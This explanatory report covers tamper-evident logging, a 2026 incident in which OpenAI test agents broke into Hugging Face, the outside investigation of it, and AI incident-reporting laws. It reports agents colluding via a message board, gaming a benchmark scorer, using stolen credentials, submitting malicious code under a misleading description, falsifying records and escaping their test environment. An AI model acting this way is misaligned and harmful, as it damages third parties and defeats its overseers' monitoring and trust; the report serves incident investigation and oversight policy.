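A tamper-evident log is built so that investigators can detect later changes to its entries. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a short value called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. The log stores a hash with each entry and links the hashes in a chain:

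**h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)**

Here r_i is entry number i, h_i is the hash stored with it, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on its entry and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier entry.

A toy hash function can demonstrate this. It puts the digits of the previous hash and the new entry side by side to make one number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose a log records that an agent copied 12, 45 and 30 files in three successive hours, and the chain has a starting value of 20. The first hash is the remainder when 2012 is divided by 97, which is 72. The second comes from 7245 and is 67, and the third comes from 6730 and is 37.

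Someone who wants to hide most of the copying now changes the second entry from 45 to 05.

| Hour | Original entry | Stored hash | Edited entry | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 72 | 12 | 72 |
| 2 | 45 | 67 | 05 | 27 |
| 3 | 30 | 37 | 30 | 14 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain gets a hash of 27 for the second hour, but the log has 67. If the editor also replaces the 67 with 27, the third hash no longer matches, even though the third entry is unchanged. In a log with a million entries, the editor would have to recalculate every hash from the changed entry onward.

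A real log needs a much stronger hash function. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could easily find different data with the same hash. SHA-256, a common standard, has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that produce the same hash.

Even with a strong function, the chain does not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent copied 45 files but tricked the logging software into recording 5, the chain would preserve the false number. The chain also does not prove that the log is complete, because the software may have failed to record some events. A custodian could also cut entries from the end. If the third hour's entry were removed, the first two would still form a valid chain.

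The custodian can also rebuild the whole chain by changing 45 to 05, recalculating the later hashes and storing 72, 27 and 14. The new log is internally consistent, so an investigator who sees nothing else can't tell it from an unaltered one. This is the main weakness when the custodian is a laboratory under investigation.

Depositing hashes with an outside party would reveal such changes. Suppose the laboratory had sent the last hash, 37, to an independent auditor at the end of the third hour. If the laboratory later produced the rebuilt log, investigators would calculate 14 and know that the log had changed since the deposit. If the laboratory cut off the third hour, the last hash would be 67, which would not match either. The auditor would never need to see the entries, so this safeguard would not create a second archive of people's conversations.

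The deposit protects only what the log contained at the time of the deposit. With daily deposits, the laboratory would have up to a day to alter an entry undetected, which is a long time in an incident involving fast-moving agents. The auditor also has to be independent of the laboratory, which rules out a cloud company with a large stake in the laboratory. A mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but not what the log originally contained.

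Erasing an entry breaks the chain, even when the deletion is lawful. The log can avoid this by chaining a hash of each record instead of the record itself: h_i = H(h_(i−1) || H(r_i)). The company can then erase a conversation when a user asks but keep its hash, so investigators can still check the chain and see that a record is missing. If OpenAI had kept such a chain for ChatGPT, with regular deposits, the two sides in the *Times* case could have counted the missing conversations, though they could not have read them.

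## How outsiders investigated the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face had logs of what OpenAI's agents did during the July 2026 attack, but the transcripts showing why they did it were held by OpenAI. For a week after the attack ended, neither company knew that the other had records of the same incident. Three outside researchers later read a large part of OpenAI's material, by agreement with the company rather than under a subpoena.

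### From the attack to its attribution

On 7 July, OpenAI's researchers began several large runs of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. They launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent concluded on 8 July that its task was impossible. It had found that other agents could see the names of folders it created on Artifactory, so it used a folder name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages the same way.

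The table shows what followed. Most of the dates and times (in UTC) come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials on the message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server return its own settings, including credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
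| 12 July | Agents spread to more servers and copy private data |
| 13 July | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about Artifactory |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face match their evidence |
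| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer.

On 19 July, the tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which agents had begun attacking. The alert had no obvious connection to Hugging Face. The link emerged the next day from credentials that agents had left on an outside storage service. Hugging Face had found the same storage account in its own investigation.

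OpenAI says the agents' attack on its own systems played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was therefore partly lucky to find out when it did. If the agents had not attacked its systems after 13 July, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate.

The delay mattered because Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. It shut the agents out without knowing whose they were, but OpenAI kept running its tests. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left on Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. If an official had asked Hugging Face on 14 July whether the danger had passed, the company would have said the attack was over, which was true of its own systems.

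### What each company could see

Hugging Face had the logs of the machines that the agents attacked. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face also hosted some of the agents' instructions. The agents put commands in a public dataset on its site, and a script on the hacked servers checked for new ones every five seconds.

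These records could show what the agents did but not what they were trying to achieve. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be exploring somewhat cautiously. Fortune added that the models might not have considered their work cheating.

OpenAI's transcripts support part of this reading and contradict the rest. One agent realised that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. Many others wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway, because its own task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Hugging Face's logs would look much the same whether an agent chose not to delete a machine or never thought of it.

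The agents used a sandbox on the cloud company Modal as a base. In a statement to Reuters that Willison quotes, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said a customer had left open an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code. Modal would have known which customer rented the sandbox, but that customer was another victim. Because the endpoint required no login, Modal's account records could not identify the intruder. Modal could still help stop the attack, and Hugging Face contacted it to have the agents locked out.

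OpenAI held nearly everything else, including the agents' instructions, their chains of thought, the message board and the models. Until 20 July, its staff had no reason to search this material for evidence of an attack on Hugging Face.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

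OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
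- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, but the investigation left out some of METR's other questions. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the damage to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of its internal investigation.

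The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for the evidence. They could not search its systems and had to ask its staff for each set of records. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either.

### Testing for missing transcripts

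OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell from these transcripts how many others the search had missed.

The outside investigators used the message board, a separate record of the same events, to estimate how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

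For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that found every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to agents in the collection. If agents outside the collection had written 5 percent of the messages, a result this good would occur only about 4 percent of the time. The investigators concluded that the collection included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and this looks sound.

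Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the outside investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90 percent of the activity. Their test also started from messages on the main board, so it could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever posting there.

The investigators also could not rule out that agents had materially altered OpenAI's copy of the board, though they thought this unlikely. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that stored the board. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail. A tamper-evident log with hashes stored elsewhere could have helped determine whether agents had altered the record.

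Messages from before 6 July were missing. OpenAI replaced Artifactory that day after agents compromised it, and told the investigators that this erased the message board the agents had been using. But OpenAI says in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage, so some of those messages may survive. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

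### An OpenAI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Even at only one million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts would take more than 30 years of full-time work to read.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, do most of the reading. They searched the whole collection for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. The model picked out passages and summarised them, and the investigators checked what they could. The model's cybersecurity safeguards initially interfered with the work, so OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them. A government using an ordinary commercial model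 might have the same problem when analysing evidence from a cyberattack.

The model's work was often poor. It overlooked a large amount of data when making one chart, and it once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its reports came to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

The model could also judge the agents it was studying too leniently. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with a harmless-looking description. The model's first summary did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

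Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, although nobody could have read that much material in six days. Using another company's model would have reduced the risk that the model reading the material would side with copies of itself, but they do not say whether OpenAI would have allowed this.

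### What the transcripts revealed

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran the internal research model and about 5 percent ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack grew out of a joint effort to cheat on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent proves that it has broken into its target by submitting a secret code stored there. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated these codes and could produce the correct code for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the code improperly.

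OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted the codes and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer that did not exist, and some thought Hugging Face might hold information about how it worked.

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the attack's peak. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and the solutions for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and found the two motives hard to separate.

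The investigators are more confident that agents understood they were breaking the rules. Some agents had ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, even though it had found the stolen credentials itself. The model searched for agents that had considered warning a person and found between three and six genuine cases, but none of those agents warned anyone.

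Some agents also falsified records of what they had done. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did this to deceive the automated scorer and seldom thought about deceiving people. That is somewhat reassuring about their intentions, but a false record could still mislead an investigator.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information from their report. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note a removal in the report.

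This did not satisfy some commenters on Wijk and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong. One was glad that OpenAI had let outsiders in, but thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why no outsiders were investigating the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own servers. They also objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, arguing that this method would fail completely if models really were conspiring with one another.

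Another reader thought the report shouldn't be called independent at all, because OpenAI could edit the text and could refuse to invite the investigators back if it disliked what they wrote. This reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when its first set of records proved inadequate. After the first visit, the investigators had asked for much broader data but said they could publish without it if they explained what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take longer. After the tests showed how much was missing, it gathered a fuller set. The investigators say the added data greatly improved their report, and they praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly.

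The extra visits went a long way toward addressing the complaint about thin evidence, raising the share of relevant activity covered from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. The seven questions stayed the same, so the complaint about scope remains.

In a footnote, the investigators say they worried that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Still, this influence may matter more than the redactions, because readers can often tell that a passage is missing but not that a sentence has been softened.

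### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigators' report and more than six weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the investigators' is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had read the investigators' report before publication and drew on it. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside their scope, as Wijk and colleagues point out.

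OpenAI (2026) covers much more. Its timeline runs from April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, through the attack on OpenAI's own systems in July. OpenAI also examines how training encouraged the agents' behaviour. It says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of what the models did in its own network and in Hugging Face's.

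The two reports sometimes disagree about the same events. OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found and shared 14 Hugging Face credentials, whereas the investigators say it found two that worked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers, while the investigators think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI also says the falsified records did not affect its graders' and monitors' logs, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use other logs.

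These differences don't change the basic story, but an official who relied on one account, especially an early one, could miss a lot. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several corrections to published accounts. One edit made a strong statement about answer keys more cautious, and OpenAI later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach thinks dated corrections like these are healthy because they preserve a record of what each organisation knew at the time.

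OpenAI is fairly open about its failures, including the lack of chain-of-thought monitoring in the research work where the attack began. No outsider has publicly checked its claim that its new monitors would have caught the agents in time. The investigators could not check it because safeguards were outside their scope.

The missing monitors were only part of the problem, because people at OpenAI twice had some of the relevant evidence. OpenAI reports that around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue.

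OpenAI does not explain why they reached these judgements. The forum post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The complaint about employees seems more serious, since the outside investigators published some of the models' reasoning. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to signs of misbehaviour during training and testing. Outsiders investigating that response would need internal messages and interviews with the people who made the decisions, because transcripts cannot replace either.

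### What METR wants from future investigations

METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents misbehave and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. The investigations would try to establish what motivated the behaviour and how training or the conditions of use led to it.

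The table compares the access METR asks for with what its investigators had at OpenAI.

| METR asks for | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
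| Retraining without some of the data, for the deepest investigations | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigation came closest to METR's standard on transcripts and interviews, which help establish what happened. It fell well short on the access needed to find the cause. OpenAI's conclusion that training had encouraged the behaviour may well be right, but no outsider has been able to test it.

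Access to the research model is the hardest request to meet. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just led an attack on another company, and letting outsiders run it would risk another attack. Without access, however, the investigators could not replay the incident with small changes, as Anthropic did with its own models, to learn what would have made the agents stop. Running the model on a machine with no route to the internet might make such tests safe enough, although OpenAI had believed that its original test environment was isolated too.

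METR's proposal also relies on companies to record their incidents and let investigators in. OpenAI did so after the victim of the attack had already made it public. A company whose agents had harmed nobody outside the company, or whose victims had not noticed, would be under much less pressure to do the same. One of the LessWrong commenters therefore wants a law requiring companies to accept an independent investigation once an incident reaches a set severity.

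## What companies must report to governments without being asked

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report some serious incidents. None of these laws requires an independent investigation, and the three states require only a short written notice. A planned US federal rule covers cyberattacks, but it puts the duty to report on the company that is attacked.

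### The duties compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
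- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

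The final version of New York's RAISE Act contains the same list, as set out in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The legislature passed the Senate's companion bill, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). Illinois copied the list into SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

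| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four items | 1 January 2027 |
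| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Date, why it qualifies, short description | Unclear |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: relevant information and possible corrective measures. Code: also the harm, chain of events and model involved | 2 August 2025 |
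| US federal cyber-incident rule | Mostly larger companies in 16 critical sectors | A substantial cyber incident that the company suffers | 72 hours after reasonably believing it happened | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A formal report, with updates | Not in force on 11 November 2026 |

All three states also require developers to notify an authority suited to the incident, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

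A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face penalties for failing to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, and in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million for repeat violations. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

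The Illinois act's section on incidents gives no start date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the reporting duty, but the act applies that date to safety frameworks and audits.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 of the AI Act applies this definition to high-risk AI systems and requires reports within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Article 55 separately covers the most capable general-purpose models and sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that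 they comply, sets similar deadlines for those models and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The federal rule would carry out the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. CISA sent the final version of the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Some victims of cyberattacks must already report under other federal rules. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists a 72-hour deadline for cleared defence contractors and a four-day deadline for publicly traded companies.

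### Why a report is not evidence

A report is the company's own summary of an incident, which others can check against logs and transcripts. Anthropic later withdrew its first explanation of its agents' break-ins, but an official who had only that explanation could not have seen what was wrong with it.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to attach logs to an incident report or to keep the logs the report is based on. A developer that learns more after reporting may file an amended report but doesn't have to. SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text of documents they publish with redactions for five years, but this covers safety frameworks and similar publications. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would probably need the developer's records to prove that a statement was false, but the law lets the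 developer delete them.

Suppose a customer's agent causes a reportable incident through OpenAI's ordinary API, and OpenAI discovers it 20 days later. SB 53 would give the company until day 35 to report it. Under its usual terms, OpenAI would delete the agent's prompts and answers from its logs on day 30. OpenAI could suspend the deletion, but SB 53 itself does not require it to do so.

The EU's Code goes further, because companies that sign it agree to keep the relevant information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. They must describe the material showing how the model was involved, but need not attach every log. The proposed CIRCIA rule would require companies to keep incident records for two years, according to Poireault (2026), in *US*. The rule would cover the victim's records rather than the developer's.

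New York could narrow the gap without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It also requires each large developer to name three contacts who will answer government inquiries, as Illinois will from January 2027. Having those contacts would save time for an official who needs records the report did not include.

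Large developers must also send California and New York summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These could alert officials to internal testing, which has no outside customers to complain about it, but they are only summaries written by the company.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. New York dropped a similar requirement from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

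A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note taking and copying.

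These conditions resemble the ones OpenAI set for its outside investigators. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The audit covers compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, published reports and risk assessments. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the act does not directly require an auditor to check whether the company reported every incident. But a developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must comply with that framework. An auditor testing compliance could therefore reasonably ask to see alerts and transcripts, and might find an incident the company had missed.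 Even so, a yearly audit would usually come too late to help during a crisis.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's cybersecurity skills. The agent leaves its test environment, enters another company's server and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, and the server keeps working.

In California the developer would probably not have to report this. The first and third kinds of critical safety incident require death or injury, and the copied files would have to contribute to more than $1 billion in damage to reach the property threshold for a catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind might apply, if the agent had deceived its developer. If it had faked its tool calls to hide the break-in, for example, the developer would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests probably would not apply,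 because the developer had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception.

The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois, because they use the same definition. An earlier version of the RAISE Act might have covered the break-in. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that that version's "safety incidents" included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. New York replaced that wording before the law took effect.

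The EU's rules come closer to requiring notice. Copying files may not seriously harm property, but if the files contained personal data, the break-in might breach EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Code also names serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. If this one was serious enough, a company that had signed the Code would have five days to report it after learning of its model's involvement. However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, but the developer could argue that its test was never meant to reach the real world.

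CIRCIA would require the company whose server the agent entered to report the incident if the rule covered that company and the loss of confidentiality was substantial. The company would have 72 hours from when it reasonably believed the incident had happened. A victim that had noticed nothing, like at least two of those in Anthropic's cases, would have no deadline until somebody told it about the break-in, and CIRCIA would not require the developer to tell the victim. The developer would have to report only if the agent had also seriously compromised the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

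### How a company can miss a deadline without breaking it

Even when an event is reportable, the deadline depends on what the company knows. Suppose the agent did deceive its developer, seriously enough to make the break-in reportable. The break-in happens on 1 March. On 3 March an engineer reads the transcript but thinks the agent's actions are part of the test. A colleague recognises the break-in on 20 March, and the company's lawyers decide on 30 March that it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

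SB 53 gives the company 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it but doesn't define the word. If the 15 days run from the colleague's discovery, the report is due on 4 April. The company might argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when its lawyers reached their conclusion, which would move the deadline to 14 April.

New York's wording leaves less room for delay. If the transcript contained enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the 72 hours ended on 6 March, even though the engineer misunderstood it. The governor's original agreement with the legislature would have started the 72 hours only when the company determined that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law added reasonable belief as a trigger, so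 a company cannot gain time by putting off its decision.

If nobody had opened the transcript, the reporting deadline would not have started running in either state, so an incident like Anthropic's from January could go unreported for months. Under any of these laws, a developer that looks hard for incidents will have more deadlines to meet than one that doesn't.

State laws narrow this loophole a little. Large developers must publish how they identify incidents and can be penalized for not following their own frameworks. A company that promised to monitor its tests and didn't could be penalized even if it never discovered an incident. But each company writes its own framework, and a cautious lawyer would advise against promising too much.

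### Testing the criteria on real incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested whether reporting criteria would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They first built a set of eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. The criteria form a flowchart covering factors including whether AI contributed, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether the event was a near miss. The flowchart leads to one of three outcomes for each incident: escalate for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard.

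They then worked through ten documented incidents, asking which criterion would have caught each one and on what evidence. They also varied the facts to see when the result would change. Under the framework, five incidents would have led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The three incidents that led to no action included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to escalate a credible warning.

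Harms that build up gradually were harder to assess. One case was a flood of sexual deepfakes that peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but the framework escalated the case by treating the images as a group. However, Gomez and colleagues report that, by the scale's numerical descriptions, the deepfakes did not reach level 4, the threshold for escalation on severity, in any single category of harm. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have relied partly on their judgement.

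The study tests its authors' own framework on incidents they chose. It could include only incidents that somebody had already noticed, and it can't show what share of serious events companies would report under SB 53 or the EU Act. Its criticisms of the laws' wording are stronger evidence because anyone can check them against the text.

Gomez and colleagues argue that these laws mostly require reports only after confirmed harm, although a developer may see a dangerous event and never learn what followed. A chatbot's operator might know that the chatbot had helped a user with a weapon but not whether the user built it. SB 53's reporting duty is slightly narrower than they describe. It covers stolen weights only when the theft results in death or bodily injury. The wording they quote, which includes property damage, comes from the law's whistleblower protections. If thieves copied a frontier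 model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would generally have no duty under SB 53 to tell California.

Gomez and colleagues also find gaps between the thresholds. A breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both of SB 53's limits for catastrophic harm. The EU's reference to fundamental rights could cover more incidents, but a developer would first have to work out which legal obligations it includes and what a violation of each would look like in its data. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's financial rules, which count customers affected, hours of disruption and money lost, and require firms to add together incidents with the same cause.

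### Should companies report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Airlines and nuclear plants have long learned from them. Gomez and colleagues cite international aviation rules that require investigation of near misses without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026 are a good argument for a reporting duty. Neither event hurt anyone, but reports of both might have led an outside specialist to ask about Artifactory before the agents reached Hugging Face. The events also show the limits of such a duty, since staff who see no reason to stop a test may not think to report it.

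The most common objection to mandatory reporting is overload. Many commenters on the proposed CIRCIA rule wanted less reporting and clearer definitions, according to MeriTalk. CISA estimates that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, as reported in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). By contrast, very few companies train frontier models, and a small specialist office could read a report on each of the 44 incidents that METR documented at four large AI companies.

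The number of reports a company must file depends on what counts as one event, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If OpenAI had reported each transcript with faked tool calls separately, it would have filed about 90 reports (7 percent of roughly 1,300 transcripts) about a single problem. Grouping events by their cause, as the EU's financial rules do, would avoid most of this duplication.

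Liability is a harder problem, because a near-miss report shows that a company's safeguards failed, and a victim's lawyers would want it as evidence. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but neither law protects a company from being sued over what it reports. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. A company that had to report its near misses there might investigate them less thoroughly, or have its lawyers write the reports. Aviation's principle of investigating without blame reduces the incentive to do this, but victims and voters may not accept it for a company whose AI agents repeatedly break into other people's computers.

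Companies also worry about confidentiality, because a useful report may describe a security flaw the developer hasn't fixed. All three states let officials pass incident reports to other parts of government. California and Illinois require officials to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security first, while New York leaves this to the office's discretion. A short first notice could leave out the technical details, but officials would then need another way to get them.

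Gomez and colleagues suggest a narrower duty. Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer would all require immediate escalation, even if no one was hurt. They compare this to the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report a single case of smallpox. The list would produce few reports and cover the theft that SB 53 leaves out. Loss of control would still need a clear definition, because the one case in that category, an autonomous agent that had pursued its own strategy, received only an alert under the framework.

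## Legal powers to demand records, and their limits

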